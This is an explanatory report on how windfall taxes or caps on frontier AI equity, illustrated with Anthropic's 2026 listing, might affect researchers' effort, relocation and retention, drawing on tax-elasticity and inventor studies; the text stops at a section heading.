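# How taxing or capping AI windfall profits would affect the effort, location and retention of top technical talent

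## What would redistribution take, and from whom?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their founders and hundreds of their employees very rich, most of them within about five years. Politicians, economists and a few of the founders have proposed sharing the gains through higher taxes on top incomes or fortunes, limits on what investors and staff may receive, or levies that a company pays in its own shares. The usual objection is that the people who build AI would then work less, leave, or never come.

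An AI windfall is the part of frontier AI profits and share gains that lies far above what was needed to attract the capital and labour behind them. Taking only that part would not drive away talent, because by definition the people would have come without it. But nobody can measure it exactly. Nothing in a researcher's share grant shows where the necessary pay stops and the windfall starts, and much of the grant is usually pay for years the researcher has yet to work.

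### How the money reaches people

Technical staff at these companies earn salaries in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, but their fortunes come from shares. Equity also matters well outside the research teams. 凤凰网's *Anthropic即将上市* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, describes a 2024 Anthropic advertisement for an administrative job (diaries, meetings, expense claims) that offered $140,000 to $190,000 a year, plus equity as an important part of the package.

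Equity comes in two main forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at the strike price, which the company sets on the day of the grant. Anthropic's options still unexercised at the end of 2023 had an average strike price of $0.52. A restricted stock unit is the company's promise to give the employee a free share once they have stayed long enough. Both vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments, typically over four years. Employees who quit early forfeit whatever hasn't vested, so vesting is the main financial reason to stay.

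Because shares in a private company are hard to sell, companies arrange tender offers, in which staff sell some of their shares to investors. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares this way over five years. OpenAI had run at least eight such sales, which paid its employees more than $9 billion. Anthropic held its first in May 2025.

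A stock market listing lets insiders sell much more stock, but only gradually, because a lock-up stops them from selling at once. At Anthropic, non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. For most holders, the lock-up ends within 180 days, by mid-May 2027, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The cofounders' lock-up lasts up to a year.

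### What the United States takes already

The tax on a dollar of equity depends heavily on its legal form. In 2026, a top earner in California pays 37% federal income tax, 2.35% for Medicare (public health insurance for older people) and 13.3% state income tax on the next dollar of wages, close to 53% in all. The same person pays 20% federal tax, a 3.8% federal surcharge on investment income and 13.3% state tax on a gain from shares held for more than a year, or about 37% in all.

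| Form of pay | When the tax falls due | Top combined rate in California |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | On payment | about 53% |
| Restricted stock units | On delivery of the shares, on their full value | about 53% |
| Ordinary options | On exercise, on the gap between market price and strike price | about 53% |
| Incentive options, if the holder keeps the shares long enough | On sale | about 37% |
| Founders' shares | On sale | about 37% |

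Private companies usually deliver the shares promised by stock units only once the firm lists or is sold, because staff would otherwise owe tax on shares they could not sell. Wilson reports that some employees of private companies do face this problem. Incentive options receive favourable tax treatment if the holder keeps the shares for at least a year after exercise and two years after the grant, but the alternative minimum tax, a separate calculation, can still produce a bill in the year of exercise. Each employee can have at most $100,000 of stock become exercisable under these options in any year, valued on the day of the grant. At $0.52 a share, that limit covers about 192,000 options, which were worth nearly $16 million at Anthropic's listing price.

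Founders have the most favorable tax position. They bought their shares for very little when the company began, and they owe no income tax on the rise in value until they sell. If they hold the shares until they die, their heirs owe no income tax on the gain during the founder's lifetime.

Californians voted on changing this in November 2026. Proposition 40 would have charged billionaires a one-time 5% tax on most of their wealth, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*, 2026). The tax on a $20 billion stake would have been $1 billion. Voters rejected it. They also passed a second measure that makes such a tax much harder to enact later (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). On the same ballot, they approved a tax on high incomes (LAist, *Tax the rich — sometimes*, 2026).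 The 13.3% above is the state's top rate before that vote.

Different taxes fall on quite different people. A higher income tax rate falls mostly on employees whose stock units have yet to vest, and who already pay about half in tax. It barely affects a founder who doesn't sell shares.

### The 232 billion dollars

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and they began trading the next day. The company sold 1.127 billion shares at that price (Anthropic, 2026), for about $93.5 billion. That money went to the company, but the listing also put a public price on awards that employees already held.

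Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, put the staff's combined wealth at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the arithmetic. The final prospectus lists 1.774 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.027 billion restricted stock units. At $83 each, the combined 2.801 billion shares are worth $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee.

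This is a rough measure of what employees own, with errors in both directions. It omits shares that staff already held outright. But it includes about $85 billion of stock units that had not vested on the day of the listing, so more than a third of the "wealth" was pay for future work. It doesn't subtract tax or the $5.2 billion that option holders must pay to exercise their options. The sum also includes any options held by former employees, who are not in the headcount.

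A few days later, Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, gave a larger figure of $433 billion, which the headline describes as an overnight gain by staff. The total includes the seven cofounders' stakes and uses a share price of $97.17. At $83 a share, those stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion together. Adding that to the $232.5 billion and scaling up to $97.17 gives $435 billion, close to Fore's figure. Very little of the total was gained overnight, since option holders alone already had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, according to 凤凰网.

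Few employees hold anything close to the mean of $43.9 million, because holdings depend mostly on hiring date. A grant of a given dollar value bought far more shares in 2023 than in 2026. Anthropic's chief financial officer received 14 million options in 2024 at a strike price of $1.30, which at $83 a share were worth over $1.1 billion before tax. Hill, a firm that invests in private companies, estimated that 598 non-founders held at least $100 million each. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former staff had vested equity worth $1 million or more before tax, so close to half of the current workforce, or more, has less than that vested. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports higher estimates from Hill, with up to 2,800 employees above $10 million and nearly everyone above $1 million. The estimates may differ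 because they treat unvested awards differently. All of them come from models, since Anthropic has not published the distribution.

Anthropic's share price fell below the listing price within days, to a low of $73.85, and first closed above $100 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On December 4 it touched a record $124.17 and dropped to $114.44 within the first minutes of trading, the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). The table multiplies each price by the same 2.801 billion shares.

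| Date (2026) | Share price | Value of staff awards | Mean per employee | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, listing price | $83.00 | $232.5 billion | $43.9 million | Canelakes |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $272.2 billion | $51.4 million | Canelakes |
| November 23, close | $87.64 | $245.5 billion | $46.3 million | Canelakes |
| Week of November 23, low | $73.85 | $206.9 billion | $39.0 million | AiSeek |
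| November 30, close | $106.45 | $298.2 billion | $56.3 million | AiSeek |
| December 4, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | $320.5 billion | $60.5 million | 每日经济新闻 |

Between the low and the price on December 4 the mean holding rose by more than $21 million in under two weeks. Many of the taxes under discussion would move it by less, which is worth remembering when someone predicts that a few percentage points will empty the laboratories. (A tax is more permanent than a bad week on the Nasdaq, so the comparison only goes so far.)

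### Rates, elasticities and two opposite effects

The marginal tax rate is the share of the next dollar earned that goes in tax. The net-of-tax rate is the share of that dollar the earner keeps, or one minus the marginal rate. The average tax rate is total tax divided by total income.

Suppose a government takes 40% of the first million dollars of income and 50% of everything above it. Someone who earns $1.2 million faces a marginal rate of 50% but an average rate of just under 42%. Someone who earns $44 million faces the same marginal rate and an average rate of almost 50%. The marginal rate affects whether someone takes on one more project. The average rate matters more for quitting or moving, because that decision puts the whole income at stake. A rise in the top rate would increase the average rate far more for the person earning $44 million than for the one earning $1.2 million.

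Economists summarise the response to a tax with an elasticity, the percentage change in an outcome for a 1% change in the net-of-tax rate (the share of each additional dollar a person keeps). If the marginal tax rate rises from 40% to 50%, the net-of-tax rate falls from 0.60 to 0.50, a cut of about 17%. With a constant elasticity e, output changes by a factor of (0.50/0.60)^e. Output therefore falls by about 4.5% at a mild elasticity of 0.25 and by about 14% at a strong one of 0.8.

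The losses also depend on the existing tax rate. A Californian whose stock units are already taxed at 53% keeps 47 cents of the next dollar. Ten more points would leave 37 cents, a cut of 21%, and the same two elasticities would then give losses of about 6% and 17%.

An elasticity of this kind usually combines two effects. The substitution effect makes people work less because each extra unit of work pays less after tax. The income effect makes people work more when a tax leaves them poorer and less when a windfall makes them richer. The income effect is modest for most employees, but it could easily be the larger of the two for a thirty-year-old with $40 million.

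The timing of a tax therefore matters a lot. A surprise, one-time tax on shares that have already vested cannot discourage the work that earned them. It has only an income effect, which would tend to keep people in their jobs longer. A tax on stock units that vest next year, however, reduces the reward for next year's work. Once a government has imposed a surprise tax on one windfall, the next generation of founders will expect it to tax theirs, and the tax will start to act like a tax on future effort.

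### Five ways to respond

People who face a higher tax, a cap or a dilution of their shares can do five things about it.

1. They can put in less effort, with shorter hours or easier problems.
2. They can change job or field. A general income tax and a levy on AI companies alone pull in different directions here. If a laboratory pays $2 million and a non-profit $300,000, a flat tax of 40% leaves a gap of $1.02 million between them and a tax of 50% leaves $850,000, so the non-profit becomes a little easier to choose. A levy on AI firms alone makes finance or ordinary software more attractive too.
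3. They can move. Leaving California for Texas, which has no state income tax, saves up to 13.3 points on later share sales, although California still claims tax on stock pay that people earned while working there. Leaving the country does less for US citizens, whom the federal government taxes wherever they live. Foreign researchers have more to gain from going.
4. They can leave earlier, to retire or to start something of their own. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raised this possibility on the morning of the listing, with no new tax in sight.
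5. They can relabel income: take it as a capital gain at 37% instead of wages at 53%, postpone a sale, or borrow against the shares.

Relabelling income reduces tax revenue without reducing research. It also shows up in tax data as a fall in reported income, just as reduced effort does, so a large elasticity of taxable income doesn't by itself show that anyone worked less. A move from San Francisco to Austin is a loss to California but may make no difference to AI. The second and fourth responses are the ones that could reduce the supply of a particular kind of expertise.

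AI safety researchers, whose main technical work is making AI systems safe or testing whether they are, make up a small part of the workforce at AI companies. If 20 of the 100 safety researchers at a hypothetical 5,000-person company leave, it loses only 0.4% of its staff but a fifth of the people who look for dangerous behaviour in its models. Replacing them takes time because the work requires experience with unreleased systems, which few outsiders can get. Most of the benefit of their work also goes to people who will never pay for it, which economists call a spillover. When the spillover is large, a researcher's salary is a poor guide to what everyone else loses when the researcher stops.

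However, a safety researcher who leaves a laboratory for an independent testing group may do as much good there, or more, and people who chose the work for its purpose may care less about tax than their colleagues do. Sudden wealth may also threaten their work. *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, by Kanchwala, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that it could distract staff from the company's safety mission. If he is right, some safety researchers will leave because they have become rich, and a tax that left them somewhat less rich might lead a few of them to stay.

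## Do high earners and inventors produce less when they are taxed more?

Most of what economists know about taxes and top earners comes from tax returns. They use several years of returns to calculate the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how much reported income changes with the net-of-tax rate. An AI laboratory can't determine from that figure alone whether its researchers will work less.

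Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2009), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, explain that this elasticity reflects not only hours worked but also how hard people work, which careers they choose, when and in what form they take their pay, and how much tax they avoid or evade. They treat 0.5 as a middling to high estimate. Most economists put the elasticity for hours alone close to zero for men of prime working age, so hours explain little of the 0.5.

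The response is also concentrated among the rich. *The Elasticity of Taxable Income* (Gruber and Saez, 2000) estimated an elasticity of 0.57 for Americans with incomes above $100,000 and less than a third of that for everyone else. Rich people may care more about tax, or they may have accountants who are better at reducing their taxable income. Kopczuk found some support for the second explanation. Across the American tax reforms of the 1980s, the elasticity depended on which deductions the law allowed, so it partly reflects the tax code.

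### Retiming and relabelling

In 1993 Congress raised the top federal income tax rate from 31% to 39.6%. *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* (Goolsbee 2000) followed the pay of several thousand corporate executives from 1991 to 1995. Their taxable income dropped sharply when the new rate took effect, with an elasticity above 1. After one year the elasticity was at most 0.4 and probably close to zero. Executives had rushed to exercise stock options in 1992, while the old rate still applied, and exercised fewer in 1993. Those without options responded about a sixth as much. The changes in pay were so concentrated that one executive accounted for over 2% of the change in wages and salaries among the million richest taxpayers.

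Hall and Liebman (2000), in *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, got the same result for 1993 with their own data but found no such shifting around other reforms. Emmanuel Saez found similar shifting around the 2013 rise in top American tax rates. The short-run elasticity was again above 1, mostly because people had brought forward capital gains and dividends. When he compared 2011 with 2015, to leave out the rush and the slump after it, he found only a small response, which reduced the projected revenue by at most 20%.

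AI staff with vested options are well placed to do the same, but those with restricted stock units cannot choose when to take their income. If Congress announced in the autumn that rates would rise in January, many option holders would exercise in December, provided they had the cash to pay the tax. Their reported income would collapse the next year, even though the laboratory had lost none of their work.

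Options also let people take some of their pay as capital gains instead of ordinary income. Goolsbee's *Taxes, High-Income Executives, and the Perils of Revenue Estimation* found that a change in the capital gains rate can lead executives to exercise their options early, so that any later rise in the share price is taxed as a capital gain. In California, the tax rate on such gains is currently about 16 percentage points lower than the rate on ordinary income.

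A 2012 reform in Uruguay shows that a tax change can lead top earners to relabel their income. The reform changed the top rates on labour income for some people within the top 1% but not others. *How do Top Earners Respond to Taxation?* (Giaccobasso, Bergolo and colleagues, 2025) linked each person's returns across several taxes to track income that moved from one tax to another. Among people who kept reporting labour income, the elasticity was 0.77. Others stopped reporting labour income, mostly because they now took their money as company profits or capital income, which Uruguay taxed at lower, flat rates. A study of labour income tax alone would have recorded the people who switched as having stopped earning. The reform still raised revenue, at an efficiency cost equal to 27% of the projected increase.

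### Why the rich look more responsive

Canadian data suggest another reason for the large elasticities among top earners. Milligan and Smart (2014), in *Taxation and Top Incomes in Canada*, found large responses to provincial tax rates in the top 1% and small responses among people below it. Dufour, Michaud and Smart (2026), in *Salience and the Elasticity of Taxable Income*, argue that top earners respond more because a top-rate reform costs them more, and that they are no more sensitive than others to the share they keep of each additional dollar.

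Consider someone who earns C$300,000. A two-point rise on income above C$100,000 costs them C$4,000, while the same rise on income above C$250,000 costs C$1,000. The reward for earning one more dollar is identical in both cases. But the larger bill is more salient, or, as TaxProf Blog's *Dufour, Michaud & Smart* (2026) puts it, "harder to miss". In general, if a reform raises the marginal rate by Δτ on income above a threshold K, the average tax rate of a person with income y rises by

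Δτ × (1 − K/y)

and this approaches the full Δτ as income grows.

Within one province, average tax rates always rise most for the richest people, so the effect of salience can't be separated from a greater sensitivity to tax among the rich. Between 2013 and 2016, Canada's four largest provinces raised their top rates by roughly two to five percentage points, on income above thresholds that ranged from C$100,000 to C$300,000. Two people with the same income in different provinces could therefore face similar marginal rates but quite different tax bills. The comparison group came from Manitoba and Saskatchewan, which did not change their rates, and the sample has about 7.6 million yearly observations.

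The detailed figures come from an earlier version, Dufour-Simard, Michaud and Smart's *Is the Elasticity of Taxable Income Mostly an Income Effect?* (2025). When the estimate ignores the size of the tax bill, the elasticity is 0.10 for people with incomes below C$200,000 and 0.98 for those above. When it accounts for the size of the bill, the figures are 0.17 and 0.59. The gap is much smaller, but 0.59 is still more than three times 0.17, so the earlier version supports the 2026 conclusion less strongly than the 2026 abstract suggests. The earlier version also estimates that each extra percentage point on the average tax rate lowers reported income by 2.4%.

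This last number has the opposite sign from the one expected, because the income effect of a bigger tax bill should make people work more. The three economists suggest two explanations. People with a larger bill may put more effort into avoiding tax, in which case no work is lost. Or many people may ignore small reforms and react only to large ones, which leaves open how they react.

An AI windfall tax would be extremely salient. A ten-point rise on income above $1 million adds 1.7 points to the average tax rate of someone who earns $1.2 million and 9.8 points for someone who earns $44 million. The Canadian sample stops at C$1 million, though, so multiplying 9.8 by 2.4% would extend the estimate far beyond the data. The Canadian result is still a reason to interpret tax returns cautiously, because reported income at the laboratories could fall considerably after such a tax before anyone did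 less research.

### American inventors since 1920

Patents avoid much of this trouble because a researcher can save far less tax by bringing forward a patent than by bringing forward an option exercise. *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly every American patent since 1920 to build a panel, a dataset that follows the same people over time. An algorithm was used to distinguish inventors who shared a name, and it wrongly merged about 1.5% of records and wrongly split a similar share. The main analysis covers 1.74 million inventors and 2.78 million patents from 1940 to 2000.

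Patents don't record what an inventor earned, so the researchers had to guess each person's tax rate. They ranked inventors by how many patents they had accumulated. They assigned the top 10% the combined federal and state rate that their state's residents faced at the 90th percentile of national income, and everyone else the rate at the median. Other data show that prolific inventors do earn more, so these guesses are reasonable on average, but they may be wrong for individual inventors.

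Inventors may also produce more in low-tax states for reasons unrelated to tax. For example, a state that cuts taxes may fund its universities or try to attract businesses in the same year. Akcigit and colleagues addressed this problem in three ways.

- **Comparing inventors within a state and year.** If New York raises its top rate, its prolific inventors face the rise and its other inventors don't. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession or a new research park, drops out of the comparison. The method also allows for each inventor's usual productivity.
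- **Using federal changes only.** A change in federal tax has a slightly different effect in each state, because of how state and federal taxes can be deducted from each other. The researchers froze each state's tax law as it stood five years earlier and calculated how much the total rate would have moved because of Washington alone. No state chose those movements to suit its own economy.
- **Following large state reforms.** For each large tax change, they mixed together other states without one until the blend matched the reforming state's record over the previous four years. They then watched the two diverge.

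The usually quoted estimate, an elasticity of about 0.8 for patents, comes from the within-state comparison and covers only inventors who patented at least once in a three-year window. A 1% higher net-of-tax rate also made an inventor 0.48 percentage points more likely to patent at all, an elasticity of 0.68. The two effects multiply, so their elasticities add up to about 1.5. Citations, a rough measure of a patent's importance, responded at least as strongly as patents. After a tax rise, there were fewer patents of every kind, including highly cited ones, but the average patent was no worse.

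At the state level, the main estimate is 1.8 for both patents and the number of inventors. Comparing each state with itself ten or twenty years earlier gives 0.8 to 1.5 for patents, and the federal method gives 2.3.

The results from large reforms are less consistent with the other estimates. Three or four years after a big rise in personal tax, states had 12% to 15% fewer patents and inventors than their matched blends. *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* converts this into an elasticity of 1.8 to 2.3, which is in line with the other estimates, but it divides by the percentage change in the tax rate (2.25 points on 34%, or 6.6%), while the others use the net-of-tax rate. Measured their way, the change is 2.25 points on 66%, or 3.4%, and the elasticity is about 3.5 to 4.4. Such a large response to a couple of points of tax is hard to believe, so the reforms are better evidence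 of the effect's direction than of its size. States that raised taxes sharply may also have been changing other things that the matched blends missed.

#### How much of it is moving?

An inventor who leaves New Jersey for Texas lowers New Jersey's patent count without lowering America's. To separate moving from lost output, Akcigit and colleagues add up four responses, each weighted by its share of patents. With their estimates the sum is

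(0.861 × 1.09) + (0.139 × 4.14) + (0.860 × 0.135) + (0.140 × 0.979) ≈ 1.77

The first two terms are lower output by inventors in companies and by independent inventors, and together they make up 1.51. The last two are moves by people from the state and by people from elsewhere, and they add only 0.25. So about 85% of the effect of personal taxes is less invention and about 15% is relocation. (Moves by founders and researchers have a literature of their own.)

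Independent inventors produced about 14% of patents but account for almost a third of the total, because their elasticity is 4.14, compared with 1.09 for inventors in companies. Almost every AI researcher at a frontier laboratory belongs with the company inventors, so 1.09 is a better starting point than 1.8.

Taxes on companies worked differently. Inventors in companies patented less when the corporate rate rose, with an elasticity of 0.49, but nearly all of the state-level loss came from invention moving elsewhere, and firms may have made the decision to move for their staff. This suggests that, under a levy on AI companies, it would be at least as important to track where laboratories move as what each researcher produces.

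AI researchers' response should be smaller than 1.09 for three reasons. The effects on individuals were weaker after 1970 than before. They were also weaker where many other people nearby worked in the same field, and few fields are as clustered as AI is around San Francisco. Finally, the estimate combines the inventor's response with the employer's, and AI employers supply computing power, an especially costly input whose quantity doesn't depend on a researcher's personal tax rate. However, the panel includes only people who patented at least once, so the individual estimates miss anyone whom taxes kept from inventing at all, and the full response could be larger for that reason.

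The "high" tax rate in this research is the rate on an income at the 90th percentile, which is a comfortable salary. The analysis did not base anyone's rate on a sum as large as $40 million.

### The model with few deterred stars

In *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) studied who becomes an inventor. They linked patent applications and grants from 1996 to 2014 to federal tax returns, which gave them the incomes of 1.2 million inventors.

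Inventors' incomes are very unequal. Between the ages of 40 and 50, the median inventor made $114,000 a year and the mean was $192,000. An inventor at the 99th percentile made $1.6 million, and the top 1% earned 22% of the total. Income also rose with citations, and inventors in the top 1% for citations averaged more than $1 million a year. The money came from pay and business income, while patent royalties contributed less than 3% even for people with highly cited patents. Income rose in the years just before the patent application, so inventors tend to apply for patents when their careers are already going well.

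The second half of the work is a model that doesn't use tax changes as evidence. In it, people choose between inventing and another job that pays everyone the same wage. An inventor's pay depends on ability and luck, both of which follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few people get most of the total. Some people never consider inventing because nobody around them did it. The rest pick whichever career offers more expected satisfaction after tax.

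Suppose first that everyone knows their own ability and luck plays no part. The model then gives

number of inventors ∝ (1 − τ)^β

total innovation ∝ (1 − τ)^(β − 1)

where τ is the tax rate on inventors and β measures how equal their abilities are. Bell and colleagues set β at 1.26 to match the incomes in the tax data. A 40% tax then leaves 48% fewer inventors than no tax would, but only 12.5% less innovation. The people who drop out are those who barely preferred inventing to the other job, and they were the weakest inventors. A star who makes $1.6 million before tax, with an ordinary wage as the alternative, stays put.

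#### Risk, foresight and other motives

Young people rarely know how good they will turn out to be. Bell and colleagues therefore ran a second version of their model, in which unforeseeable luck causes 90% of the inequality. The effect of a tax then depends heavily on inventors' attitudes to risk. If inventors value every dollar equally, a 40% tax reduces innovation by 70.5%. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that each extra dollar means less to them, the loss is 9.4%. They argue that the tax matters only to inventors who have already become rich, and that these inventors hardly miss the money.

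That argument doesn't work for every tax. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, losing a tenth of one's income reduces satisfaction by the same amount at $10 million as at $100,000, so a flat tax on all inventors' pay should deter cautious people as much as bold ones. The paper's general formula has this property because its exponent on the net-of-tax rate doesn't include risk aversion. The gap between 9.4% and 70.5% must come from something in the simulation that the formula leaves out, and the 9.4% is less trustworthy than the 12.5%.

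The argument is strong for a tax on the jackpot alone. Suppose a job at a start-up pays $200,000, with a 2% chance of paying $10 million instead, and a government takes 40% of everything above $1 million. Expected pay falls from $396,000 to $324,000, an 18% cut that would matter to someone who values every dollar equally. For someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of pay, the tax is only as bad as a guaranteed pay cut of 0.9%, or about $1,900 a year. Many taxes on AI windfalls would look like this to an engineer deciding which start-up to join.

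A researcher who already holds $40 million of unvested stock units in a listed company faces little uncertainty about whether a large payoff will come. The share price can still move, but the tax takes a largely known sum out of next year's pay. The argument that risk aversion weakens the tax's disincentive applies to people who don't yet know whether they will earn a large payoff.

If inventing is so risky, cautious people must be choosing it partly for reasons other than money, such as interest in the work, and tax doesn't change those reasons. This is plausible, but Bell and colleagues infer it from how the payoffs are distributed and didn't measure anyone's motives.

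Of the model's assumptions, the single outside wage may fit AI worst. In the model, a brilliant inventor who quits earns the same as anybody else, so the brilliant ones stay. A leading AI researcher could trade for a hedge fund or start a company that the tax doesn't cover. A general income tax would still apply to those jobs, but a levy on AI pay alone would not, and under such a levy the best researchers may have the strongest reasons to leave.

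#### The Tax Foundation's reading

Watson draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same work in *A High Tax Rate on Star Inventors Lowers Total Innovation*, written for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. He reports that raising the tax on inventors from 0% to 30% lowers forecast innovation by about 5 percentage points, and raising it from 30% to 60% lowers it by roughly another 15.

He has a point that the damage grows as rates rise. Each extra point of tax takes a bigger share of what the inventor still keeps, so "limited" losses from a low starting rate are a poor guide to the losses for a Californian who already pays 53%. But he presents the numbers as findings from data on 1.2 million inventors, when they are forecasts from a model that took its spread of incomes from those data. Bell and colleagues write that they offer no direct evidence for these predictions. In the version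 of the model where people know their ability, a tax drives out the least productive inventors, so it gives weak support to a warning about losing stars.

### Do the two papers conflict?

The table applies the main estimates to one case, a Californian whose marginal rate on stock units rises from 53% to 63%.

| What falls | Source | Elasticity | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' taxable pay, after one year | Goolsbee | at most 0.4 | at most 9% |
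| Reported income of people above $100,000 | Gruber and Saez | 0.57 | 13% |
| Patents by inventors in companies | Akcigit and colleagues | 1.09 | 23% |
| Number of inventors, in the model | Bell and colleagues | 1.26 | 26% |
| Total innovation, in the model | Bell and colleagues | 0.26 | 6% |

The 23% and 6% figures could both be true, even of the same person, because they describe different responses to tax. Akcigit and colleagues measured what existing inventors produced within a few years of a tax change. Bell and colleagues modelled a choice that people make once, often decades before their best work, and left out how hard they work afterwards. A star who would never give up inventing might still respond to a higher tax by working fewer days or stopping after one good patent.

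In the model with known ability, a tax removes the weakest inventors, so average quality should rise, but in the patent records it hardly changed. The state-level elasticities were 1.8 for the number of inventors and 1.5 for citations, compared with the 1.26 and 0.26 expected from the model. Citations did respond slightly less than the number of inventors, as predicted, but the gap was much smaller than expected. The most likely explanation is that good inventors also produced less, which the model cannot show.

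So the model can't support the claim that taxes leave stars' output unchanged. The patent evidence should count for more for people already at the laboratories, because it records actual behaviour, though 1.09 is a high figure for the reasons above. There is little evidence besides the model on how taxes would affect the next generation's choice of career. The model's numbers apply better to a levy on AI pay than to a general income tax, because it taxes inventors but not people in the other job.

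### What patents miss in AI

Patent counts could easily miss any effect of taxes on AI research, because firms patent some inventions far more readily than others. Akcigit and colleagues cite evidence that chemical companies took up patenting by the early twentieth century because rivals could take a product apart and copy it. By the late twentieth century, firms were patenting 81% of patentable chemical inventions. Secrecy works better when rivals can't examine the invention. An AI company can sell access to a model for years without revealing how it was trained, and much of its most valuable research stays secret as a result. Other AI research appears in papers or as free code.

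Patent counts would miss nearly all safety research, because a test that catches a model deceiving its users, or a report that delays a dangerous release, seldom leads to a patent. The data on hours worked and on executives' option exercises don't measure this work any better.

The 6% estimate also rests on an assumption that doesn't hold for safety research. Bell and colleagues assumed that an invention's social value rises in proportion to the inventor's pay, because citations and incomes rose together in their data. Losing the worst-paid inventors therefore removes little value in their model. If a safety researcher's value is unrelated to pay, the people a tax deters are as valuable, on average, as those who stay. The share of value lost then equals the share of people lost, and the same ten-point tax rise in the same model reduces value by 26% instead of 6%. This assumes that safety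 researchers weigh money as heavily as the inventors in the model do, and many of them probably don't.

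## Do researchers and founders leave places that tax them more?

Moves are easier to measure than changes in effort because patents list inventors' addresses and tax returns show where people live. Showing that tax caused a move is harder, because places with low taxes usually have other attractions too, and inventors still move to California despite its high taxes.

A researcher who leaves a city usually leaves a job or an office too, while a billionaire can change legal residence and keep running the same company.

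### Foreign stars and home-grown stars

Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used patent records to follow inventors across eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000. They focused on superstars, the top 1% by citations, who averaged 1,019 lifetime citations compared with 11 for the median inventor. The main sample leaves out people who owned their own patents, so the results apply to salaried employees more than to founders.

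As in the study of American patents since 1920, the three economists compare people in the same place and year. They compare superstars with somewhat less successful inventors, who are much less likely to earn enough to pay the top rate.

Foreign superstars responded much more to taxes than home-grown ones. The elasticity of the number of foreign superstars with respect to the net-of-tax rate was between 0.63 and 1, depending on the comparison group, compared with about 0.03 for home-grown superstars. European patent records gave similar figures of 0.76 for foreign superstars and 0.02 for home-grown ones. These elasticities imply that a country raising its top tax rate from 40% to 50% would have up to 17% fewer foreign superstars and about 0.5% fewer home-grown ones.

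The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a separate test, because Russian inventors could rarely emigrate before it. Afterwards, the best of them were more likely than lower-ranked ones to choose countries with lower top tax rates.

In the standard model of how people choose where to live, foreigners could respond more strongly to tax even if they care about it no more than natives do.

### A formula for choosing a place

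In this model, each inventor compares every possible place and picks the most satisfying one. Satisfaction depends on pay after tax, on how pleasant and expensive the place is, on the cost of moving there, and on personal tastes that no economist can observe. Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, write the result for moves from an origin o to a destination d as

ln(P_od / P_oo) = α[ln(1 − τ_d) − ln(1 − τ_o)] + α[ln w_d − ln w_o] + [Z_d − Z_o] − C_od

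P_od is the share of the origin's inventors who move to the destination in a given year, and P_oo is the share who stay. The tax rate is τ, pay before tax is w, Z covers amenities and living costs, and C is the cost of moving. The number α measures how strongly people respond to a difference in after-tax pay.

Tax and pay have the same coefficient, so an employer can offset a tax difference by paying more. A top earner keeps about 47 cents of the next dollar of wages in California and about 61 cents in Texas, so a California employer would have to pay about 28% more to offset the difference.

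The model also explains much of the gap between foreign and home-grown inventors. When people keep 1% more of their pay in one place, the number who choose it rises by α(1 − P)%, where P is the share of the group who already choose it. If α is 1 for everyone, and a country has 97% of its home-grown stars and 2% of foreign stars living in it, the elasticity is 0.03 for the home-grown stars and 0.98 for the foreign ones. These percentages are illustrative, but they show that both groups could have the same underlying sensitivity to tax, α, even though their elasticities differ. Family, language and habit keep nearly all home-grown stars at home, and few of them are close to leaving.

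A French AI researcher who has spent ten years in San Francisco and has children at school there probably responds to taxes more like a home-grown star than like a recruit who is still in Paris.

### Moves between American states

Americans can change states without a visa or a new language, so tax differences should matter more between states than between countries. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) estimated that star scientists' moves between states had a long-run elasticity of 1.8 for personal income tax and 1.9 for corporate income tax. They found no sign that local innovative firms had been doing unusually well or badly in the years before a tax change, which makes it less likely that something else caused both the change and the moves.

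The corporate tax had no effect in states that tax a company only on its sales there. Moving scientists out of those states saves a company little or no tax. California taxes companies by their sales to Californian customers, according to *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026). A higher Californian tax on AI profits would therefore give a laboratory little reason to move its researchers, as long as the state kept that rule.

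The elasticity of 1.8 is much larger than 0.03, but it applies to movers, who are a small group. In Murata and Nakajima's data, which cover 1977 to 2009, about 2.6% of top inventors (the top 5% by patents over the previous ten years) moved to another state in an average year. If one state's tax rise cut the share of pay they keep by 10%, an elasticity of 1.8 would raise the departure rate to about 3.2%. Over a decade, the state would lose an extra 5% or 6% of its top inventors, and fewer new ones would arrive. The true rates are probably higher, because patent records miss anyone who did not apply for a patent in both the year before and the year after a move.

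### What one arrival does for the neighbours

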